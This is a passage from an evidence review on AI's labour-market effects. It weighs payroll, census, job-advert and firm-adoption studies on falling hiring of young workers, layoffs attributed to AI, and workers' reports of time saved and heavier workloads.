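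The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. Mass dismissals would have raised the rate at which young workers left their jobs. Instead that rate fell, and the drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure.

Employment growth also differed with how AI was used. Using Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where use of AI to automate work was one standard deviation higher. Among workers over 50, the difference was less than one point. Use of AI to augment work had no clear relationship with young people's employment and was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers in their forties.

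Base pay hardly changed, and starting pay for young recruits had no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. This is only weak evidence against a fall in demand for beginners. One might expect employers who want fewer of them to offer less, but pay often changes slowly, and the records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares.

### How far the 19 percent can be trusted

In a version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample that goes back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference shrank to 9 points and was only marginally statistically significant.

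They interpret this in two ways. If AI replaces the kind of formal knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's effect, and 18 is the better estimate. If the pandemic left graduates worse prepared for work, employers may have avoided them for reasons unrelated to AI, and 9 is better. The two explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. But the gap also appears among jobs that few graduates do, so worse university education can't explain all of it.

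National surveys also show a much smaller gap. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the payroll data, but about 2 points and indistinguishable from zero in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. The two sources agree in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than others. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the discrepancy. The payroll figures are therefore better evidence about banks and consulting firms than about schools and hospitals, and it would be a mistake to apply the 19 percent figure to all young Americans.

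Government records that match workers to employers offer more support. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, sorts industries in each state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, but it stayed stable in less exposed industries. As in the payroll study, most of the fall came from reduced hiring.

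The hiring rate for young workers in Tucker's data had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because the number of young workers had fallen. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 30 a year, its hiring rate is 30 percent. If it later has 87 young workers and hires 26 a year, the rate is still about 30 percent, even though it hires four fewer young people a year.

Both studies also find that young people's prospects in exposed and unexposed work began to diverge before ChatGPT's release, around the start of the pandemic. Something other than AI must have caused that early divergence. Economists have proposed several possible causes, which would have different observable effects.

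| Explanation | Which young workers should suffer most | When the gap should stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest rates | Those whose employers are sensitive to borrowing costs | After rates peak and start to fall |
| Remote work | Those in jobs that people can do from home | When remote work stops spreading, or firms learn to train people remotely |
| Pandemic over-hiring | Those in technology and other sectors that hired too many people | When employment returns to its earlier path |
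| AI | Those whose tasks AI can take over | Not while AI keeps improving and firms keep adopting it |

### Interest rates

In March 2022, the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of interest-rate rises in forty years. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that the rises explain the fall in hiring better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI and has an interest in the answer. They found that job adverts in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. Almost half of the job losses that the 2025 version of the payroll study found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI launched its version of ChatGPT for large companies that August.

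A general hiring freeze can look like a cut aimed at the young. Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks at each age from 22 to 65, and for a year it dismisses no one and hires no one of any age. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, from 400 to 300. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

This is a good reason not to treat the age pattern alone as proof of automation. But if this explanation accounted for the whole gap, the gap should be smaller in jobs that people commonly enter before they are 22. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among workers aged 18 to 21 and in occupations with few graduates.

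The interest-rate explanation also implies that the gap should close once borrowing gets cheaper. Rates stabilised and then fell, yet the gap kept growing until at least June 2026. That counts against the explanation, but less than it seems to, because a single drop in hiring in 2022 could keep widening the gap for years. If the insurer hired 80 new clerks a year instead of 100, its youngest group would shrink by 5 percent after one year and by 20 percent after four. But young people change jobs often, which would speed up the adjustment, and cheaper borrowing should have revived hiring by now.

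Direct tests suggest that interest rates played at most a partial role. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to rates, their estimate of about 18 points hardly changed. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make or build things, so it may miss how rate rises affected offices. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment by mid-2025, but finds no evidence that it caused the sudden drop in hiring.

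### Remote work

Remote work may make beginners slower to train and harder to supervise, which would give firms a reason to prefer experienced people. A beginner in an office can ask the person at the next desk why a claim looks odd. At home, they have to message or call someone, and a manager may not notice that they are stuck.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this explanation using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. In all four countries, the junior share of new hires fell to roughly 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly ones people can do from home. Rankings of occupations by AI exposure and by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical. A study that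 looks only at AI may therefore attribute the effects of remote work to AI.

Lambert and Schindler estimated the effect of each measure separately, then estimated both effects together so that each estimate accounts for the other measure. The table shows how much further the junior share of new hires fell in occupations one standard deviation higher on each measure.

| | Estimated separately | Estimated together |
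|---|---|---|
| Suitability for remote work | −1.69 points | −1.42 points |
| Exposure to AI | −1.34 points | −0.41 points |

The estimate for remote work changes little, while the one for AI shrinks by more than two-thirds. Actual remote work has an effect similar to that of suitability for it. Firms that advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted their hiring towards experienced people by about one percentage point more than comparable firms did. Lambert and Schindler had no equally good measure of which firms had adopted AI, so they could not run the same test for AI.

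In the payroll data, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap of about 15 points between the most and least exposed fifths after allowing for remote work. They also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. The studies seem to disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler use online CVs and classify people as junior by job title and work history, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues classify workers by age. A 24-year-old hired as a "senior associate" would count as young in the payroll study but not as junior in Lambert and Schindler's.

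Even in jobs that people can't do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher, which wouldn't be expected if remote work explained everything. The exposed jobs in this group include bank tellers, receptionists, file clerks and bookkeeping clerks, so the result is particularly relevant to routine office work. The classification is debatable, since a bookkeeper can plausibly work from home. Remote work also doesn't obviously explain why the gap is associated with using AI to automate work but not with using it to augment work.

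I would still not dismiss remote work as a cause, because it gives employers a plausible reason to avoid beginners in particular, and it arrived before the decline. It may also have made automation easier. The economist David Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate pieces of digital work, which AI could then take over. If he is right, controlling for remote work also removes part of AI's effect from an estimate.

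### Pandemic over-hiring

Technology employment grew sharply in the early 2020s and has softened since, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Firms that hired too many people during the pandemic would hire fewer afterwards. But only about one in ten young graduates works in the technology industry. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the payroll study's results, and excluding technology firms makes the gap only slightly smaller.

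The over-hiring explanation also implies that employment should fall back to its old level and stop. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen about 30 points by the same measure. The fall had erased the pandemic gain by November 2022, and it continued until relative employment was about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level.

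Entry-level hiring could fall below its normal level for a while if firms kept the extra people they hired in 2021 and so needed fewer beginners. A law firm that hired three years' worth of paralegals in 2021 might not need another until 2024. But the gap was still widening in 2026, by which time many of those recruits would have left or moved up. Over-hiring therefore probably explains much of the early fall but little of the recent one.

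### Whether AI came early enough

The AI explanation also has a timing problem. If firms cut entry-level hiring because they had automated the work, the cuts should follow adoption. But Tucker finds that hiring fell abruptly when ChatGPT came out, before more than a handful of employers could have reorganised work around it. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used their broadest set of controls in a February 2026 update, the decline in occupations exposed to AI became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which publishes monthly updates of the payroll figures, says that factors other than AI probably drove the earlier declines.

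In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) come closer to observing adoption. They used CVs and job adverts covering about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Before 2023, junior employment had moved in parallel at adopters and other firms. Within six quarters, junior employment at adopters had fallen by about 9 percent relative to other firms, while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. Most of the fall again came from slower hiring.

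They also compared firms that adopted at different times. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after a firm's first such advert and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This is harder to blame on a national shock such as an interest-rate rise, which would hit early and late adopters at the same time. Adopters' adverts for junior jobs also stopped listing many of the tasks AI can do. However, adopters are much larger than other firms and chose when to adopt, so something else in their plans could have led them both to adopt AI and to hire fewer juniors. The measure also misses firms whose employees use AI without an official project. Early-career employment has fallen in Denmark too, but researchers found that AI adoption was not the cause there.

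Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that some employers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. A manager who thinks software will soon handle simple claims may not want to hire a clerk now only to dismiss her in two years. This would explain why hiring fell so soon and why so few people lost existing jobs, though the researchers can't test the explanation directly with their data. It also implies that some of the decline could reverse if employers find that they expected too much of AI.

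Two studies using job adverts from the same supplier had different findings. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that junior and senior adverts in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since 2022, while Lambert and Schindler found that exposed occupations increasingly asked for more than three years' experience. The first study relied on the supplier's judgement of seniority from job titles and descriptions, and the second used the years of experience each advert required. If an employer kept the title "analyst" but began to demand four years' experience, the change could appear only in the second study.

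Employers are also changing what the jobs involve. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to rate the tasks in more than nine million American job adverts. From the third quarter of 2023, the average advert contained fewer tasks that AI could speed up. About 52 percent of the decline came from firms advertising fewer jobs exposed to AI, and 39 percent from new descriptions of similar jobs. Adverts for senior jobs changed first, which doesn't fit a simple account in which AI removes entry-level jobs and leaves the rest unchanged.

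### Evidence from Britain

British vacancies have nearly halved since their peak in 2022. In *Canaries in the column?*, a post on a Bank of England staff blog, Schlicht (2026) finds that online job adverts fell by 15 percent in the third of occupations most exposed to AI and by 6 percent in the least exposed third. The steepest falls were in customer service (23 percent) and administrative work (22 percent). These adverts are for workers of every age. Schlicht considers it too early to attribute the pattern to AI, because over-hiring, remote work, higher minimum wages and higher payroll taxes could also have contributed.

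Evidence on British firms points more clearly to a fall in junior jobs. According to Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink found that firms highly exposed to AI cut employment by 4.5 percent, almost entirely in junior roles. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that the study covered 75 million periods of employment and measured the effect 18 months after ChatGPT's release. The study compares firms by the occupations they employ, so remote work could explain some of the difference. But Britain is the one country where Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires after they accounted for remote work, though only in one of their two ways of grouping the data.

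LinkedIn's figures are less alarming. *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), a brief that the British government's AI & the Future of Work Unit wrote with LinkedIn, reports that entry-level hiring has fallen about as fast as overall hiring, which was down 14 percent in the year to April 2026. Entry-level hiring fell by 29 percent for accountants and 27 percent for software engineers, but rose by 25 percent for shop assistants. In law, senior hiring fell faster than junior hiring.

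In engineering, by contrast, entry-level hiring was down 19 percent and senior hiring 10 percent. That gap appeared only in early 2026. The interest-rate rises of 2022 and the pandemic's shift to remote work do not easily explain such a recent gap, and it coincides with much better coding agents. But the evidence covers one field over a few months, and the gap may not last, according to the brief.

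## What employers that use AI have done to staffing

Scoring occupations by their exposure to AI treats a bank that has given AI to all its clerks the same as one that has banned it. A more direct test is to compare staffing changes at employers that use AI with those at employers that don't. So far, these comparisons show little sign that employers using AI have cut staff faster, even though more and more companies are blaming AI for layoffs.

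### Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots

The strongest evidence comes from Denmark, where employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as in the United States. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) covers 11 occupations that are highly exposed to chatbots, including office clerks, accountants, customer support specialists and software developers. In a late 2024 survey, about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces said whether they used chatbots at work and whether their employer encouraged it. The paper links their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

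About 43 percent of employers encouraged chatbot use, and 6 percent banned it. The study compares how staffing has changed since November 2022 at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and at other workplaces that employ people in the same occupation. The two groups were otherwise fairly alike. Within an occupation, characteristics such as a firm's size, age and productivity explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in which employers encouraged chatbots.

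People who took up chatbots were already better paid. Those whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 percent more than similar people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. The whole gap existed before ChatGPT came out, so looking only at data from 2024, rather than at changes over time, might have wrongly suggested that chatbots raise pay.

Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, either for people who used chatbots or at workplaces that encouraged their use, and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. They also found no effect among daily users, or at employers that had also bought their own chatbot and trained staff to use it.

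In several of these occupations, early-career jobs have become scarcer in Denmark, as they have in the United States. But the early-career share of employment changed no differently at encouraging workplaces than at the others. The largest fall consistent with the data is 0.33 percentage points. If all the encouraging workplaces, 43 percent of the total, had a fall that large, the overall share would drop by

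0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points,

which is less than a quarter of the actual decline of about 0.6 points. Hosseini and Lichtinger's American study did find that adopters cut junior jobs, but its adopters had advertised for people to build AI into the firm's work. That is a bigger commitment than encouraging staff to use a chatbot.

Another limitation of the Danish comparison is that both groups of workplaces included chatbot users. Where the employer encouraged use, 18 percent of workers used chatbots daily, compared with about 7 percent where the employer had done nothing to promote them. If workplaces needed 10 percent fewer hours from each additional daily user, total hours would fall by 1.1 percent (10 percent of the 11-point difference), which is too little for the study to rule out.

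A comparison between employers would also miss a hiring freeze that affected all of them, which could happen if managers everywhere expected AI to improve. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that 99.5 percent of people who didn't use chatbots said the technology had not affected their earnings. That is some reassurance about pay, but the survey excluded anyone who had failed to get a job.

Employers seem to have found other uses for the time that chatbots saved. About 85 percent of users spent it on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took longer breaks. Around 17 percent of users at workplaces that promoted chatbots had taken on new tasks because of them, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. Roughly a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Teachers, for example, now had to detect homework written by AI.

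The study's main limit is its date. Employers had much less reason to replace a claims clerk with a 2024 chatbot than they now have to replace one with an agent that can open the file, update the records and send the letter. The Danish results are good evidence that early chatbots did not displace workers, but weak evidence about 2026.

### American firms that pay for AI

A more recent American study, *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026), matched the payments that customers made through Ramp, an expense company, with employment histories from online professional profiles. The data ran up to February 2026. The study counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and separated the third of adopters that spent the most per employee from the rest.

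| | Never adopted | Lower spending on AI | Highest spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average number of employees | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median growth in the year before adoption* | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | – | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Estimated effect on employment | – | −0.6% | +10.2% |

*For firms that never adopted, the year to December 2024.

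The study found that employment grew by about 10 percent in the two years after adoption, but only among the highest spenders. For the other adopters, the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The highest spenders are also very small. Multiplying the number of firms by their average size gives about 44,000 employees at the highest spenders and 768,000 at the other adopters, so the growth figure covers roughly one in 18 people who work for an adopter.

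As the table shows, firms that bought AI were already growing faster. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared adopters with firms that adopted later and eventually spent similar amounts. This removes some of the bias, but not the bias from timing. A start-up that raises $10 million in March may buy coding agents and hire ten engineers by the summer. The funding would have caused both, so a start-up that won't raise money until next year is a poor guide to what the first would have done without AI. About 34 percent of adopters had venture capital, compared with 9.5 percent of firms that never adopted.

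Some of this bias seems to remain. In 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption, employment at the highest spenders already differed significantly from employment at the later adopters. Chance alone would produce such a difference in about one month in 20. The estimated gain also reaches 32 percent after 18 months, which software costing about $400 per employee a year is unlikely to have produced by itself. Much of the 10 percent is probably growth that would have happened anyway. Still, administrative staff at the heavy users of AI grew by about 8 percent and customer service staff by about 6 percent, when both should have shrunk if these employers were replacing office staff on a large scale.

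*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) handles the selection problem better by using the fact that firms buy software on cycles fixed in advance. A firm whose contracts come up for renewal just after an AI coding assistant is launched is likely to adopt it sooner than a firm whose contracts run for two more years, for reasons unrelated to hiring plans. Adopters hired fewer early-career workers from outside but did not lose or dismiss more of their existing staff, which fits the American payroll data on young workers. The fall in hiring was at large firms, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the growth in entry-level jobs at Ramp's small, heavy spenders. Some of the people the large firms didn't hire may have found work at smaller ones.

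Employers can also cut back on freelancers, who don't appear in their headcount. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), an economist at Ramp, looked at firms that had relied on online freelancers before ChatGPT. These firms took up AI more than others and spent less on freelancers. For each dollar by which freelance spending fell, AI spending rose by only about three cents. Firms may have moved some of the work to their own employees or stopped doing it, so this doesn't show that AI did the same work for 3 percent of the price. The Danish and American counts of employees don't include freelancers who lose clients this way.

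### What executives report and expect

Most executives say AI has not yet changed the size of their workforce. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. According to SIEPR, US Census Bureau data show that only 5 percent of firms report any effect on employment, with as many reporting gains as losses.

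The same executives expect AI to have more effect over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and reducing employment by 0.7 percent. They therefore expect higher output to account for a little over half of the productivity gain. Employees in the survey expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5 percent. American executives in a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), part of the US central bank, expected a larger cut of 1.2 percent. If every American employer cut that much, nearly two million jobs would go over three years, which is far from a collapse in office work.

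Two business surveys had gloomier results. In a survey by the business magazine Chief Executive, 31 percent of companies said AI had already helped them reduce headcount. S&P Global found that, over the past year, the share of firms where AI had reduced staff was five points higher than the share where it had added staff. That gap could mean 5 percent against none or 25 percent against 20, and it doesn't show how many jobs were involved. Differences in wording alone would not easily explain why the magazine's result is so far from the others. Companies that chose to answer its survey may be unusually keen on AI, so the Census figure is the safer guide to the typical firm.

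A firm that reports no effect on headcount may also have decided not to create some jobs because of AI. TechInformed's *Is AI actually replacing workers, or just changing what they do?* cites an accounting firm that said AI had raised its output capacity by 30 to 40 percent and reduced the need for a planned staff expansion. Nobody lost a job there, so an executive could truthfully report that AI had not reduced the workforce.

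### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

News reports most often use figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. It counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). They cited AI for 20,992 of those cuts, or 28 percent, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

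That brings the total to 142,393 for the year and 214,218 since Challenger began counting AI as a reason in 2023. The running total is consistent with earlier reports. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) gave 71,683 up to November 2025, and later figures imply another 142 that December. Adding this year's 142,393 gives 214,218.

Announced job cuts attributed to AI have averaged about 13,000 a month this year. American employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so these cuts would be less than 1 percent of the total even if all of them happened and AI caused every one.

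The monthly figures also swing too much to track how much work AI is taking over. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, according to CME Group (2026), and for 1,265 in October. A few big announcements can cause these swings. In November, Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, announced 15,790. If Challenger counted the whole plan under AI, the company probably accounts for most of November's AI total.

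November's figures show AI-related cuts spreading beyond technology companies. But many of the product supply jobs are probably in factories and warehouses, since that work is largely making and moving goods. Some of those jobs won't disappear for years. The insurance cuts are more relevant to office work. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its own cuts.

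Part of this year's rise in job cuts attributed to AI probably comes from companies giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway. Technology companies accounted for most of the AI-related announcements before November. Up to October, employers had attributed about 73,000 more cuts to AI than in the same months of 2025, yet technology companies' cuts for all reasons had risen by only about 30,000. A change in the stated reason is the simpler explanation for this difference, although other causes of layoffs may have faded just as AI became important.

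### What three companies said and did

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union challenged the cuts at Australia's workplace tribunal, arguing that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank admitted that it still needed the jobs, apologised and let the staff stay.

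Klarna, a Swedish payments company, only partly reversed its shift from customer service staff to AI. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. The following year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people to talk to customers again. Its own workforce had shrunk by about two-fifths, from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, largely because it stopped replacing people who left. That reduction makes Klarna weak evidence that AI can't replace office workers, though it is sometimes cited as proof.

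Jack Dorsey, the chief executive of Block, another payments company, cited AI as a reason for laying off 40 percent of its staff in early 2026, according to Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*. Block had grown from about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019 to about 13,000 four years later, so it might have made deep cuts even without AI. After the layoffs, it was still well above its pre-pandemic size.

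### Why the stated reason can mislead

Executives have good reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. "It's the kind of thing investors want to hear," Peter Cappelli, a management scholar at the Wharton School, told CFO Brew in *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*. Blaming AI makes a chief executive sound forward-looking and avoids admitting to falling sales or past over-hiring. Executives also have to justify their spending on AI, and a smaller payroll looks like a return on it.

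Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accused companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs, and the investor Marc Andreessen calls AI a "silver bullet excuse" for firms with too many staff. Both would rather the public didn't blame AI for unemployment, so their claims aren't much more reliable than those of the companies they criticise. The Commonwealth Bank case is better evidence because the bank had to defend its explanation but failed to do so.

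Sometimes AI leads to layoffs without taking over anyone's work. A company may dismiss staff in one product area to pay for AI in another, or to free up cash for computing. It can then truthfully say the cuts are "related to AI", but that isn't evidence that software can do the work of the people it dismissed. Economists measuring automation should exclude such cuts.

Employers can also understate AI's role, since they choose how to explain job cuts unless a disclosure law requires more. Saying that software has replaced people may anger a union, worry customers or attract political attention, and a vague word like "restructuring" avoids this. In November 2025 companies attributed 20,217 job cuts to restructuring, more than three times as many as they attributed to AI, and some of that restructuring may have involved automation.

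The larger gap in the count is probably the jobs that employers leave unfilled. According to SIEPR, human resources executives say that AI's effects are clearest where firms merge roles or avoid hiring. Neither requires an announcement. If an insurer has 1,000 clerks, 15 percent leave each year and it replaces none, it will have about 614 after three years without laying anyone off.

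## What office and software workers say has changed

In surveys, most office workers who use AI say it saves them a little time, which they spend on other work. Programmers describe a bigger change, from writing code themselves to directing AI and checking the code it writes. Both accounts rely on workers' own judgment, which can be wrong. Programmers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

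### Use and time saved in the office

The share of American workers who use AI depends on what a survey counts as use. In September 2025, 21 percent of 5,010 workers told Pew Research Center that they did at least some of their work with AI, up from 16 percent a year earlier. Gallup found that 52 percent used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026 and 15 percent used it daily, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

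Two other surveys look further apart than they are. U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that by March, 55 percent of workers had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, such as writing or looking things up. But 30 percent of those people hadn't used it in the previous week, so only 0.55 × 0.70, or about 39 percent of workers, had. That matches the Real-Time Population Survey, a nationally representative online survey. It found that 39.2 percent had used generative AI for work in the past week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

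Both surveys asked people who had used AI that week how many more hours they would have needed to finish their work without it. The Census Bureau got these answers.

| Time saved in the past week | Share of that week's users |
|---|---|
| More than four hours | 15% |
| Three to four hours | 15% |
| One to two hours | 31% |
| Less than one hour | 25% |
| None | 10% |
| AI made the work take longer | 3% |

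Bick, Blandin and Deming estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* that generative AI saves 2.2 percent of all working hours, based on the Real-Time Population Survey. If users work the same hours as everyone else, they save about 5.5 percent of their working time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week.

A few people seem to save far more. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 20,275 American workers that summer. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week. Nine percent said it saved them at least eight, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The Census answers imply that only about 6 percent of workers save four hours or more. Better tools or different wording may explain part of the difference, but Lazer and colleagues also used an online panel that wasn't a random sample, and such panels may attract heavy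 users of technology. The finding that a small group accounts for most of the savings is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 51 percent of leaders used AI frequently in mid-2026, compared with 26 percent of employees who manage nobody. This difference may help explain why most ordinary workers didn't share the bosses' experience in a survey described in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026). Gallup also found that AI users were more likely to hold good jobs already (Jones, 2026, *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*), so if they are happier at work than other people, AI may not be the reason.

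Workers are also more positive than executives about AI's effect on productivity. In May 2026, 65 percent of employees at organisations that had adopted AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity and efficiency. Yet nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on their firm's productivity. Both groups could be right if people finish some tasks sooner but the firm doesn't produce more.

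### Where the saved time goes

Humlum and Vestergaard report that 85 percent of Danish chatbot users put the time they saved into other tasks and about 30 percent spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, so some evidently did both.

In an October 2026 poll of 1,068 Americans in computer-based jobs, by contrast, only 26 percent of AI users said they spent the saved time on extra work, according to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026). The wording of the questions could explain much of the gap. A clerk who finishes her letters early and starts the filing has moved to another task, but she may have no more to do than before. The Danish result therefore doesn't show that people are working harder.

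Other answers suggest that employers expect more. In the same American poll, 46 percent of AI users said they had to handle more work after they started using it. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned that poll, but Lazer and colleagues, who had no such commercial interest, found a similar pattern. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66 percent of workers said their employer had expected more of them since AI became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people used it. Demanding employers may also push AI hardest, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

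Work can become more tiring even if the hours stay the same. Suppose a claims clerk spends 30 minutes on each claim, 12 of them deciding what to pay, and handles 16 claims in an eight-hour day. If AI does some of the reading and cuts the time per claim to 21 minutes, she can handle almost 23. She then spends about 4.6 hours a day making decisions instead of 3.2, with less time on easier work in between.

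Some workers also give themselves more to do. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), followed a technology company of about 200 people for eight months. Employees took on tasks that others used to do and sent requests to AI during lunch or just before leaving their desks, often without being asked. The study is detailed, but it covers only one company, where employees were keen to use AI. In Gallup's broader survey, reported in Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in mental effort or collaboration. The time savings are consistent with Microsoft's Copilot trial, which measured a fall in time spent on email but not in meetings.

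### Poor output, pressure and monitoring

AI can save time for the writer of a report while making more work for its reader. In a 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford's Social Media Lab, 40 percent of 1,150 American desk workers said that in the past month they had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. Recipients estimated that each case took them nearly two hours to deal with. They can't always tell whether a bad memo came from AI or from a careless colleague, so the 40 percent is partly guesswork. A survey that measures only the time people save themselves would miss this extra work.

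In a study reported by Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI saves time, but most companies waste the gain, study shows* (2026), nearly half of respondents said they spent more time managing AI than doing the work itself. Glean, which sells AI tools for searching company information, calls this supervision "botsitting". It reports that 53 percent of workers can't reach critical information through their AI systems, and that workers whose systems have better access are less likely to pass on work they can't explain. The complaint is plausible, but the implied remedy, giving AI systems better access to company information, is close to what Glean sells.

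Some employers have made AI use effectively compulsory. Shopify, an online retail company, told its staff in 2025 that using AI was now a basic expectation. According to Cawley, bosses now consider AI use in appraisals. Company AI systems can record every request, so a manager can count how often each person uses them. Judging staff by this count rewards use rather than results, because a clerk can raise hers by asking for a summary of an email she has already read.

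Encouragement seems to work better than that. At Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots, users reported bigger gains in speed, quality and job satisfaction than users elsewhere. The effect of outright pressure on satisfaction is less clear. *US workers are less engaged at their jobs than ever* (Moore, 2026) reports that many people, particularly remote workers, blame AI for the fall in engagement that Gallup measured. But engagement can fall for many reasons, and workers who are unhappy with their jobs may be more likely to blame the software.

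### What programmers say

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, received more than 49,000 responses to its worldwide survey of developers in mid-2025. Among respondents, 84 percent used AI tools or planned to, but more distrusted the accuracy of the tools' output (46 percent) than trusted it (33 percent). The most common frustration, chosen by 66 percent, was with answers that were "almost right, but not quite". Respondents chose whether to take part, and their complaints about accuracy were about much weaker tools than today's.

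*How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) reports on the company's August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers and its interviews with 53. On average, they said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, up from 28 percent a year before, and reported a productivity gain of 50 percent, up from 20 percent. They also said that 27 percent of the work they did with Claude, such as small repairs and extra tools, wouldn't otherwise have been done. But more than half thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. One engineer said their job had become mainly reviewing and revising code.

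Usage records supported employees' reports that they were delegating more work. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions that the company's coding agent took without human input rose from about 10 to about 21. By August 2026, agents there were working far more hours than employees. The employees have a stake in Claude's success, so their enthusiasm may not be typical.

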